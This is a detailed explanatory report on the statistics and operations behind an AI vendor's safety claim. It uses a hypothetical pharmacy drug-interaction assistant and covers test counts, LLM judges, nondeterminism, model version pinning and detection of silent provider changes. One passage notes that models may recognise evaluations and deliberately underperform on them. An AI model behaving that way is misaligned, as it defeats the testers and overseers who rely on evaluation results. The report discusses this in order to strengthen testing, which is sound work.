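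A well-aimed attack can also provide much more evidence than an ordinary question. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, imagines a tester who gets a harmful answer out of an unsafe system nine times in ten, and out of an acceptable one once in ten. If that tester tries once and fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A tester using ordinary prompts to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 clean answers to lower the odds by the same factor. These rates are illustrative. A real vendor would have to find out how often its testers succeed against both safe and unsafe products, because a failed attack provides no evidence if the two rates are equal.

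Vendors should run all these cases through the finished product. The Singapore pilot required this, according to its main report, AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. Stamatis and colleagues ran their simulated tests on Ash's conversational model alone, without the separate classifier that screens for suicide risk in the live app, so their scores describe only one layer of the product. Testing individual parts afterwards is still useful because, as IMDA points out, an application can give a correct answer even when its search retrieved irrelevant documents. The pharmacy assistant might answer a question about simvastatin correctly from its training data, and a broken search would then go unnoticed until somebody asked about a rarer drug.

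### What a clean result proves

Suppose the assistant fails in a share p of cases. It passes one case with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

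p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In the pharmacy firm's case, with 200 dangerous conversations a month, it gives these limits:

| Tests, all passed | Upper bound | Missed warnings still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19 a month |
| 100 | 3% | 6 a month |
| 300 | 1% | 2 a month |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every five months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every four years |

300 clean tests only just support the firm's claim. The true rate may be much lower, but these tests can't show that. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the firm would need about 30,000 clean tests, which is as many dangerous conversations as it handles in twelve and a half years.

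IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. This is sensible advice for covering the subject, but even a perfect score on 50 prompts is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. The guide also underestimates how many prompts it takes to detect rare failures. A footnote gives roughly 10,000 as the number needed to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. That many prompts would give only a 63% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰) of seeing even one failure, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000.

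One failure in 300 cases raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and the firm would need 473 cases with no more than that one failure to get back to 1%. Repairing the fault and passing the same 300 cases would not restore the 1% bound, because it shows only that the firm has fixed the failures it knows about. When the harm is severe, such as encouragement of self-harm, IMDA recommends repairing and re-testing until no failures remain. That is good engineering, but a new bound requires cases that played no part in the repair, so the firm should keep a sealed set that its developers never see.

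At 95% confidence, an assistant can also pass by luck. If a hundred firms each sold an assistant that missed exactly 1% of interactions, about five would pass all 300 tests.

### Thirty questions asked a hundred times

Rerunning a test costs almost nothing, but a vendor has to pay a pharmacist to write a new one. A vendor could therefore ask 30 questions 100 times each and report 3,000 tests. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean results would give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. But if a question that passes once always passes, the vendor has only 30 independent results, and the bound is 9.5%.

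Most products fall between these extremes. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction from survey research. The vendor divides the number of runs by

1 + ρ(m − 1)

where m is the number of runs per question and ρ measures how similar the results for one question are, from 0 (no more alike than results for different questions) to 1 (identical). For 30 questions with 100 runs each:

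| ρ | Equivalent number of independent tests | Upper bound if all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 59 | 5% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

Stamatis and colleagues used this design. They asked Ash 30 questions about suicide 100 times each and counted how often it answered directly, which is appropriate for some of the questions and dangerous for others. Ash answered directly in 11.27% of runs on average, but it never answered 20 of the questions directly. Clinicians rated ten questions as medium risk. Ash never answered eight of those directly, so it must have answered the other two directly about 92% of the time. The published averages imply a ρ of at least 0.5, which makes the 3,000 runs worth about 55 independent tests.

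Treating repeated runs of the same question as independent can make a single odd question look like a general pattern. On the six most dangerous questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered directly in 13.67% of runs and Ash in 0.17%. Stamatis and colleagues report the difference as highly significant, using a test that treats all 600 runs per model as independent. But 81 of GPT-5.1's 82 direct answers came from one question. That question deserves attention, but the result is weak evidence of how the two systems would compare on another set of six questions.

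Rewording a question causes the same trouble. If the pharmacy firm builds its 300 cases from 30 drug pairs, each in ten wordings, and ρ is 0.5, it has the equivalent of about 55 cases and a bound of 5%. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The margin of error tripled when he accounted for questions that shared a passage. A vendor doesn't need a statistician to follow his method, because *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that does the calculation from an ordinary table of test results.

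If every run passes, however, the results contain no information about how failures cluster, and software will calculate a misleading margin of error of zero. The firm then has to take ρ from an earlier version that sometimes failed, or assume the worst case and count each drug pair once.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Repeats serve a different purpose, which is finding failures that happen only some of the time. A language model scores every possible next fragment of text. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a fragment other than the highest-scoring one, and at temperature zero it always picks the highest. Even then, the same question doesn't always get the same answer.

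The likely reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. On a provider's shared machines, the order of addition can depend on how many other customers' requests are being processed. This usually makes no difference, but when two fragments have almost equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their ranking, so that one reply begins "Do not take" and the next begins "Take care". The model then writes the rest of each reply to fit its opening.

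In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, running each request five times at each of four temperatures. Another model labeled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of the requests received different labels on different runs at temperature zero, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1. Larsen says rounding probably caused the variation at temperature zero but did not isolate it, and some of the variation came from the labeling model. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also reports failures at temperature zero. With only three runs per prompt, most prompts looked free of failures for several of the models it tested.

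The number of runs a vendor needs depends on what it wants to know. Larsen recommends one run at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Those numbers are for finding a model's usual decision, and a vendor looking for dangerous exceptions needs more. If the assistant leaves out a warning one time in ten, three runs have a 27% chance of catching the omission, ten have a 65% chance and thirty have a 96% chance. A majority vote over the runs would discard the rare replies the vendor is looking for.

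Repeating the same questions soon stops improving an estimate of the average failure rate. In one of Miller's examples, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, running each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. More runs can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variance between runs prediction noise and the variance from the choice of questions data noise. When Wang compares two models on the same questions, prediction noise is usually larger, because much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. It does not cancel out when a vendor estimates the failure rate of a single product.

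Miller advises against lowering the temperature during tests to get steadier results, because this changes the behaviour under test and can turn a question the product sometimes fails into one it always passes. IMDA suggests a lower temperature when results vary a lot, but as a change to the product itself. The pharmacy firm can follow both recommendations if it tests at the temperature its customers will get.

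### Mistakes by the grader

Somebody has to decide whether each reply contains an adequate warning. An LLM judge, a language model used to grade another model's answers, can do this for thousands of replies at little cost, but it makes mistakes in both directions. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a correction. Written for failures instead of correct answers, it is

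true failure rate = (observed rate − a) ÷ (c − a)

where c is the share of real failures that the judge catches and a is the share of good replies that it wrongly fails.

If the judge catches four failures in five and never raises a false alarm, an observed failure rate of 1% means a true rate of 0.01 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25%. The same correction applies when the test finds no failures. After 300 passes, the upper bound on the true failure rate is 1.25%, and the firm needs about 375 passes to lower it to 1%.

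False alarms, by contrast, raise the measured failure rate. If the judge also fails 2% of good replies, an assistant with a true failure rate of 1% will appear to fail 2.8% of the time. False alarms are easier to deal with than missed failures, because a pharmacist can recheck the about eight replies in 300 that the judge rejected, while finding the missed failures would mean searching the 292 or so that it passed.

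To measure c, the firm needs replies that a person has already identified as bad. A good product produces few of them, so the firm may have to write some, as it did when it planted wrong drafts to check its human reviewers. If the judge catches 40 out of 50, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. At the low end, an observed bad-reply rate of 1% means a true rate of about 1.5%. This uncertainty shrinks slowly as the sample grows. In one example from Lee, Zeng and colleagues, with a mediocre judge, it takes about 200 human-graded replies to narrow the result to a range of ten percentage points. That may be enough to compare chatbots of middling quality, but it is too wide to support a claim that only 1% of replies are bad.

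The firm should probably not use an LLM judge for its core 300 cases, because a pharmacist can grade them all in ten hours at two minutes each. Simple code can help by checking that both drug names appear in the first two sentences. IMDA warns that such rules miss paraphrases. It also warns that LLM judges may favour longer answers, which is a problem when the grader has to notice a warning buried in the last line.

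A firm that publishes figures from a judge should give readers enough information to correct them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting the judge's error rates, the number of human-graded examples, and whether the result is raw or corrected. It also warns against assuming that a judge makes the same errors on every model, so the pharmacy firm has to check its judge again when it changes the model behind its assistant. Changing the judge can also change the results. When Larsen graded the same replies from one model with two different judges, the share of requests with inconsistent labels was 32% with the first and 27% with the second.

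### Test cases and real customers

This arithmetic holds only if the test cases resemble the conversations the claim is about. Suppose that 270 of the firm's 300 questions name both drugs and only 30 describe them indirectly, but that in real use 30% of the dangerous questions are indirect. Even if the assistant passes every test, it has passed only 30 indirect questions, so it could still fail 9.5% of the indirect questions in real use. That would be 0.3 × 9.5% = 2.9% of all dangerous conversations, or almost six missed warnings a month, when the test results seemed to rule out more than two. The firm can avoid the problem by matching the mix of questions in its logs, or by testing more indirect questions and reporting those results separately.

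Tests can also overstate how often a product fails in use. Stamatis and colleagues found far higher failure rates on published suicide and self-harm tests than in an audit of Ash's real conversations, partly because many test questions were unusually extreme and the live app had an extra safeguard. Deliberately hostile tests are useful for finding faults, but their scores don't estimate how often ordinary customers will encounter them.

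A model may also behave differently because it has recognised a test. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect, and that extra questions may not help. If the model first works out that it is being tested and then follows one strategy throughout, even a thousand clean answers are evidence only of how it behaves under that strategy, which may not be how it behaves with customers. For the pharmacy firm this is probably a smaller danger than misspelt drug names, since a model has little obvious reason to hide gaps in its knowledge of antibiotics. The firm can easily take precautions anyway. The model sees only text, so the firm can send its tests through the normal product, worded like real messages.

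### What the vendor knows that outsiders don't

The vendor is better placed than anyone else to do much of this work. The pharmacy firm knows which leaflets are confusing and which brand names its customers use. It can also see from its logs how often people ask indirectly, while an outside tester without access to them has to guess. A public benchmark contains none of the shorthand that pharmacists use. Slingshot used this advantage when it trained Ash's separate risk classifier on real usage instead of examples its developers had made up.

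The logs also contain people's medical details, so the firm needs a lawful basis for using them and should remove names first. Stamatis and colleagues used only de-identified conversations from users who had opted in for their audit, and a university ethics board approved the study. Users who agree may differ from those who refuse, so relying on consent can bias the results.

A vendor that knows where its assistant is weak can also easily cheat, even unintentionally, by leaving out questions about those weaknesses or deciding after a bad result that the questions were unfair. IMDA recommends setting the pass mark before testing and documenting the evidence for any later change. The firm could also have an outside pharmacist write the sealed cases from a sample of the logs.

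### How long the result lasts

Suppose the firm does all this and the assistant passes 300 independent cases, graded by a pharmacist and mixed in the same proportions as real questions. The firm can then say, with 95% confidence, that configuration 14 missed fewer than 1 in 100 listed interactions at the time of the test. The claim no longer applies once the configuration changes. IMDA also advises retesting on a regular schedule and when users report problems the suite doesn't cover.

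After launch, the firm can strengthen the result by having a pharmacist check real conversations. If she finds no failures in three months' worth of dangerous conversations, about 600, those alone put an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate in such conversations. But the count applies to one configuration, and it starts again when the firm replaces its leaflets or rewrites its instructions. If the product changes every three months, the firm can't use real conversations to support a claim much stricter than 1 in 200, however careful the firm is. It can gather more evidence by delaying its own changes, but it doesn't control when the provider makes changes.

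## Fixing the model version

The pharmacy firm's claim covers only configuration 14, so the firm must keep that configuration until the claim expires. It can keep its own leaflets and instructions unchanged, but whether it can do the same for the model depends on whether the provider's model name always refers to the same version.

### Names that move and names that stay put

The firm's software sends a model identifier with every request. A snapshot's identifier always refers to the same version, but the provider can change which version an alias refers to. For example, OpenAI's chat-latest is an alias for a model that ChatGPT currently uses, though OpenAI recommends a different model for finished products. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the alias's release on 5 May 2026 and its moves to new snapshots on 28 May, 24 June and 6 August. The longest gap was 43 days. The pharmacy firm would handle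 about 290 dangerous conversations in that time, slightly too few to support a 1% claim before the model changed again, even if a pharmacist checked them all and found no failures.

A model name's form doesn't reveal whether it is an alias or a snapshot. The name claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that from the 4.6 generation on, undated names are fixed and any updated version gets a new name. OpenAI stopped putting dates in its main model names with GPT-5.6. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists gpt-5.6-sol as the snapshot and gpt-5.6 as an alias for it.

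In January 2026 OpenAI moved the alias gpt-realtime-mini, a voice model of the kind a talking toy might use, from an October snapshot to a December one. It kept the October version available under its dated name. A thread on OpenAI's community forum compares the two under the heading of a regression in non-English voice products. That is only a complaint, but OpenAI doesn't promise that an alias will behave the same after it moves. *Backward compatibility*, part of its API reference, classes changes in behaviour between snapshots as compatible changes. (An API is the interface through which a vendor's software sends requests.)

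### What to record with every test

Chishti and colleagues recommend logging a model identifier and a time with every test run. Their own experiment shows why. They used Claude through its web interface, which displays no fixed version identifier, so when Sonnet 4's database function failed on the second day they couldn't rule out a new version. The pharmacy firm needs a fuller record:

| Item | What the firm writes down |
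|---|---|
| Model | The platform, the identifier it sent, and the identifier that came back with the reply |
| Settings | The API version and every setting, including those left at their defaults |
| Instructions | The full text |
| Documents | Each leaflet and its date, how the software cuts it into passages, and the search index |
| Filters | The version of each of the firm's own filters, and whatever the provider discloses about its filters |
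| Date | The day and hour of each run |

The record should include default settings because providers change them between models. For example, reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem before it replies. OpenAI set it to medium by default in GPT-5, to none in GPT-5.1 and back to medium in GPT-5.5. If a firm left the setting blank and upgraded from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and then to GPT-5.5, its reasoning effort would have changed twice.

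Vendors can no longer control some settings. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the latest version of its API rejects any request that specifies a temperature. A vendor using that version can't choose a temperature for testing or keep it constant afterwards.

The document index can depend on a rented model too. Search by meaning uses an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that similar passages get similar lists. Google shut down its embedding model text-embedding-004 on 14 January 2026, according to AI Tools History Archive's *AI API deprecations and model retirements*. Lists from different embedding models aren't comparable, so firms that used this one had to index all their documents again. A change like this would end the pharmacy firm's configuration 14, even if the model that writes the answers stayed the same.

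The firm should keep these records on its own machines. OpenAI used to store customers' instructions and run their tests, but in June 2026 it announced that it would shut down both services on 30 November.

### How long a version lasts

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for retiring models:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | Six months for most models, three for specialised ones, as little as two weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models |
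| Earliest retirement date | Not part of the notice policy | Published for each active model |
| A recent example | GPT-5's August 2025 snapshot closes on 11 December 2026, after 16 months | Sonnet 4.5's September 2025 snapshot closed on 30 November 2026, after 14 months |
| Requests after that date | Fail | Fail |

OpenAI promises longer notice, but a vendor can't rely on getting all of it. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would close on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, although its policy promises six for generally available models. The policy allows a faster timeline for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no such reason in its announcement. The announcement does suggest that some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model closes.

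Anthropic's published dates are more useful for planning. It released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 and has committed not to retire it before 16 April 2027. In a year, the pharmacy firm would handle 2,400 dangerous conversations. If a pharmacist checked every one and found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 800. Supporting a claim of 1 in 1,000 would take 15 months of checking without a failure, so Anthropic might retire the model before the firm had enough evidence, even if the firm changed nothing.

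The same model can have different retirement dates on different platforms. *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a tracker of retirement notices, reports that Microsoft set 31 March 2026 as the retirement date for standard deployments of OpenAI's GPT-4o on its Azure cloud, more than nine months before OpenAI's own date. Amazon and Google also set their own dates for the Claude models they serve. Google retires its own models too, and listed 1 June 2026 as the retirement date for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

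Azure also scheduled automatic upgrades of those GPT-4o deployments from 9 March. If a vendor missed the notice, its product would have kept working, but possibly on a model the vendor had never tested. On OpenAI's or Anthropic's own service, the product's requests would have failed once the model was retired. A pharmacist using it would then at least know that she had no answer. For a product that gives warnings about medicines, failure is the safer default, so a vendor should turn off automatic upgrades wherever the platform allows it.

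A vendor can guard against missed emails by having its software check daily for a closing date. OpenAI includes the date in the model information its API returns.

### What a fixed version leaves free

Anthropic promises not to change the weights and configuration behind a model name, but this promise does not cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic, which uses the model's scores to choose each fragment of text. If a stable model starts behaving differently, Anthropic considers an update to this infrastructure the most likely cause.

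OpenAI's changelog contains two such updates from early 2026. In February, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing the serving software, without changing the weights. In March, it fixed a small bug in GPT-5.4's image encoder, the part that converts pictures into numbers, without renaming the model. It told customers they didn't need to do anything. That was good advice for most, but a pharmacy firm whose users photographed medicine boxes would have needed to repeat its photo tests.

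Other possible changes are harder to see from outside. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) write that a provider might change hardware, store weights at lower precision to save money, or use lighter models at busy times. They also detected actual changes at several companies that host models. Anthropic denies ever lowering quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

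Hidden instructions can also change. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which X's users received the chatbot Grok with altered instructions. Its maker, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A vendor that sends its own instructions directly to a model through an API avoids some of this risk, but one that builds on a provider's ready-made toolkit inherits the provider's instructions and defaults.

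The quality complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 had this kind of cause. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes that affected Claude Code and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, but not the API. In March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Later that month, a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning on every turn of some sessions. In April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had found no problem with the instruction, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew it four days after adding it. A customer who recorded the model identifier would have seen no change during this period.

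### Three faults at Anthropic

The best-documented failures under an unchanged model name happened at Anthropic in August and September 2025. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the company's own account, describes three separate bugs that overlapped in time.

The first, which began on 5 August, sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version able to read much longer texts. Initially this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load raised that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose first request went to the wrong server would probably have the next ones go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one request misrouted.

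The second bug corrupted the output. On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to text fragments that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained obvious syntax errors. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

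The third bug began on the same day, with new code for choosing the next fragment. The code exposed an older fault in the compiler, the program that translates software into instructions for the chip. Parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precision and could rank different fragments as most probable, and sometimes the most probable one dropped out of consideration. If the most probable opening for the simvastatin answer was "Do not take", the model might have had to begin with something else. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5, and its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), later listed Opus 3 as affected too.

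None of the three involved new weights, so specifying the dated snapshot of Sonnet 4 did not protect a vendor from them. The platform made far more difference. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The pharmacy firm's record therefore has to include the platform.

A status notice that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted at the time referred to "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. This was fair for most of the month but not for the worst hours. Even the small percentage would have mattered to the pharmacy firm. It would have handled about 16,000 conversations between 5 and 29 August, and at 0.8% about 130 of them would have gone to the wrong servers, including one or two about a dangerous interaction.

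Anthropic was slow to find the bugs. Its evaluations didn't reproduce what users were reporting, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The bugs also differed in their symptoms and timing, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic has since published more about these faults than providers usually do. This makes such failures easier to document at Anthropic than elsewhere, but it isn't evidence that other providers have fewer of them.

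### Requests that go to a different model

Providers sometimes deliberately send requests to a different model. In early 2026 OpenAI automatically checked requests to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, for possible cyberattacks. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that a flagged request went to the less capable GPT-5.2, and that repeated flags could redirect all of an account's requests. The product showed a notice and the logs recorded which model answered, but the notices came late for some users. A statement quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* describes notifications in OpenAI's coding products as still to be added when requests were already being redirected.

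Anthropic's Fable 5 has a similar safeguard. When a classifier flags a request about certain kinds of biology, Opus 5 answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic revised these classifiers in August 2026 without renaming the model, so a question that got through in July could be handled differently in September.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that its apps switch models automatically, but vendors using the API must opt in. If they don't, Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* says the API returns a refusal with a label identifying the classifier responsible. The pharmacy firm should leave switching off unless it has tested the second model as thoroughly as the first. It should also log every refusal and check that the model named in each reply is the one it requested. If the pharmacist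 sees only a refusal, it still counts as a missed warning under the firm's claim, which is another reason to have the lookup table.

### A study from 2023 and its misreading

Many writers cite *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* as proof that models can change while keeping the same name. In it, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in March and June 2023. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. Chishti and colleagues repeat these figures and say the fall happened "without any version change".

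The study doesn't show that a snapshot changed, because it compared two dated versions, from March and June, that OpenAI offered as separate snapshots. It is good evidence that using an alias is risky, because a vendor that used the plain name gpt-4 would have moved from one version to the other. In an announcement that year, quoted in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, OpenAI conceded that a new version might do worse at some tasks and advised customers who needed stability to fix the model version at gpt-4-0314, the March snapshot.

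The coding result has a second problem. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that the June version often put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running even if the code itself was correct. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou stripped out the extra text in a revision, the June version did better than the March one. So the original figures don't show that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

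They are still relevant to a vendor whose software reads the model's output. Suppose the pharmacy firm's filter looks for both drug names in the first two sentences, and a new version begins its replies with a heading and a table. The filter would reject those replies even if their medical content were better than before.

### Renting a version or hosting one

A vendor can also download an open-weight model, one whose weights its maker has published, and run it on machines that the vendor controls. The three choices compare like this:

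| | Alias | Snapshot | Open-weight model on the vendor's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | The provider can change the version at any time | Fixed weights, but the serving software and filters can change | The vendor decides when anything changes |
| Cost | Pay per use, plus frequent re-testing | Pay per use, plus re-testing before each retirement | Machines and staff, however few the customers |
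| Security fixes | Arrive automatically, including new weights | Arrive automatically, except for new weights | The vendor has to find and install them |
| Quality | The provider's latest, with occasional setbacks | Steady, but falls behind newer models | Limited to models whose makers publish the weights |

A firm that hosts the model itself can give the strongest evidence that it is still running the version it tested. It can publish a hash of the weights, a short code computed from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single number. An outside checker with access to the firm's machines can then recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. No customer can do this with a rented model. The firm still has to record its hardware and serving software, since either can change how the model's calculations are rounded, but it chooses when to replace them.

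For a small firm, the cost is hard to justify. Suppose each of the pharmacy firm's 20,000 monthly conversations uses 3,000 tokens (fragments of text) of input and 300 of output. At GPT-5.6 Sol's promotional price in 2026, $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million of output, that comes to

60 × $4 + 6 × $20 = $360 a month

If a machine that could run a suitable open-weight model rented for $3 an hour, running it day and night, as the firm would have to, would cost about $2,190 a month. The firm would need six times as many customers before the two costs were equal, or twelve times as many if it also rented a backup machine. One of its eight people would also have to maintain the system and be available when it failed.

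Keeping a model version fixed makes security harder to maintain. If somebody discovers a new way to make a model give dangerous advice, a snapshot's weights keep the weakness until the vendor moves to a new version, although the provider may add a filter in the meantime. A vendor that runs the model on its own machines has to write that filter itself. It also has to repair security holes in the serving software, and every repair changes the configuration it tested.

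Paying another company to host an open-weight model is cheaper, but the host can stop offering it. The data company Snowflake scheduled two of OpenAI's open-weight models for removal from its service on 1 May 2026, according to its *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, gives customers 14 days' notice before removing a model. The vendor can still move the same weights to another host, which it could not do with GPT-4o.

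For most small vendors, a snapshot is the best choice for the model that writes the answers. An alias is useful for trying out new versions but not for a product with a published safety claim. Hosting makes more sense for small components with a narrow job, such as the classifier that detects a user in crisis, because they can run on modest machines and the firm's safety argument may depend on them most.

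### When access ends

A vendor that rents a model can lose access to it altogether, sometimes with much less warning than a retirement notice gives. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes classifiers that rate the risk of requests to GPT-5 and later models. If a customer's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If the vendor attaches an anonymous identifier to each user's requests, OpenAI can block a single user instead of the whole organisation. Without them, one person who keeps asking the pharmacy assistant about poisons could put the service at risk for every pharmacy.

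Providers also cut off whole products, as OpenAI did with the toy maker FoloToy in 2025, and a government can interrupt access for reasons unrelated to the vendor. Anthropic temporarily suspended Fable 5 in 2026 because of US export restrictions, according to AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*.

The pharmacy firm should decide in advance what its users will see when the assistant is unavailable. Its lookup table can still show fixed warnings for listed drug pairs without a model, with a notice that the assistant is unavailable and that the absence of a warning doesn't mean two drugs are safe together. If that isn't enough for its customers, the firm can keep a model snapshot from a second provider ready. Grading the 300 core cases for a second model would take a pharmacist another ten hours, and she would have to repeat the work whenever the firm changed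 its leaflets or instructions.

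## Detecting changes nobody announced

A silent change is a change in how the served model behaves that comes with no notice and no new version name. The pharmacy firm could look for one by rerunning its safety tests, but this is a slow alarm. Suppose a change raises the share of missed interactions from 1% to 3%. To have an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the firm needs this many cases from before the change and as many again from after it:

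n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 765

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The middle bracket measures how much the two failure counts vary by luck. A slightly fuller formula gives about 770, and a pharmacist would need almost 26 hours to grade each set of that size. Checking real conversations is no faster, because 770 dangerous ones take nearly four months to arrive. In that time the assistant would miss about 23 interactions instead of 8.

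The firm needs fewer cases if it reruns the same ones each time. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows that only the cases whose result flips between the two runs help to reveal a decline. If the change breaks 2% of the cases and repairs none, about 340 are enough, partly because this test looks only for a decline. In practice the firm would need more, because ordinary randomness flips some results in both directions. Even 340 cases take 11 hours to grade, which the firm can't do every day. But it can check every hour whether the model's output has changed at all, and run safety tests only when it has.

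### What log probabilities add

Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could choose. The log probability is the natural logarithm of that probability. A token with a probability of 90% has a log probability of −0.11, and one with 5% has −3.0. Some services return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the text.

Log probabilities can reveal a change that doesn't show in the text. Suppose the probability that the simvastatin answer begins with "Do" falls from 90% to 80%. At temperature zero the model still begins with "Do" every time, but the log probability falls from −0.11 to −0.22.

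Log probabilities also vary when nobody has changed anything, for the same rounding reasons that make replies vary. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks and found that the values fluctuated around steady averages. Their method therefore compares averages:

1. Send the letter "x" and request one token of output, with the log probabilities of the leading candidates.
2. Repeat this several times in each of two periods. If a candidate is missing from a response, give it the lowest value in that response, since its true value can't be higher.
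3. Average each candidate's log probability within each period.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each candidate, and average these differences.

For n candidates with averages aᵢ in one period and bᵢ in the other, the result is

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

In an invented example with three candidates and ten responses a day:

| First token | Monday's average | Tuesday's average | Difference |
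|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.40 | −0.55 | 0.15 |
| "It" | −1.60 | −1.30 | 0.30 |
| "X" | −2.50 | −2.65 | 0.15 |

S is (0.15 + 0.30 + 0.15) ÷ 3 = 0.20. The method then uses a permutation test to check whether chance could explain a difference this large. It pools the 20 responses, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates S. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.20 or more, the p-value is 0.004, and a real change is a better explanation than chance.

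### Accuracy and cost

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They gave some versions a little extra training, deleted weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They measured each method by its AUC, the chance that it gives a real change a higher score than a comparison in which nothing changed. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

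| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities after "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing, which compares longer replies | 0.670 | $146 |

The lead in accuracy over the algebra questions may be due to chance, because the margins of error overlap, but the cost is more than 2,000 times lower. The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and assume one request per prompt per hour, so collecting ten responses takes ten hours. Ten requests an hour would still cost only $1.42 a year.

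The method often detected a single step of extra training on one conversation. A change that small would probably not affect advice about simvastatin. The tested models were far smaller than the ones most vendors rent, so the method's accuracy may differ on a commercial service.

### Four months of hourly checks

The low cost allowed Chauvin and colleagues to track 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. Each hour they compared the latest 24 responses with the previous 24. They counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the candidates' probabilities typically shifted by a factor of about 2.7, so the change in the invented example would not have counted.

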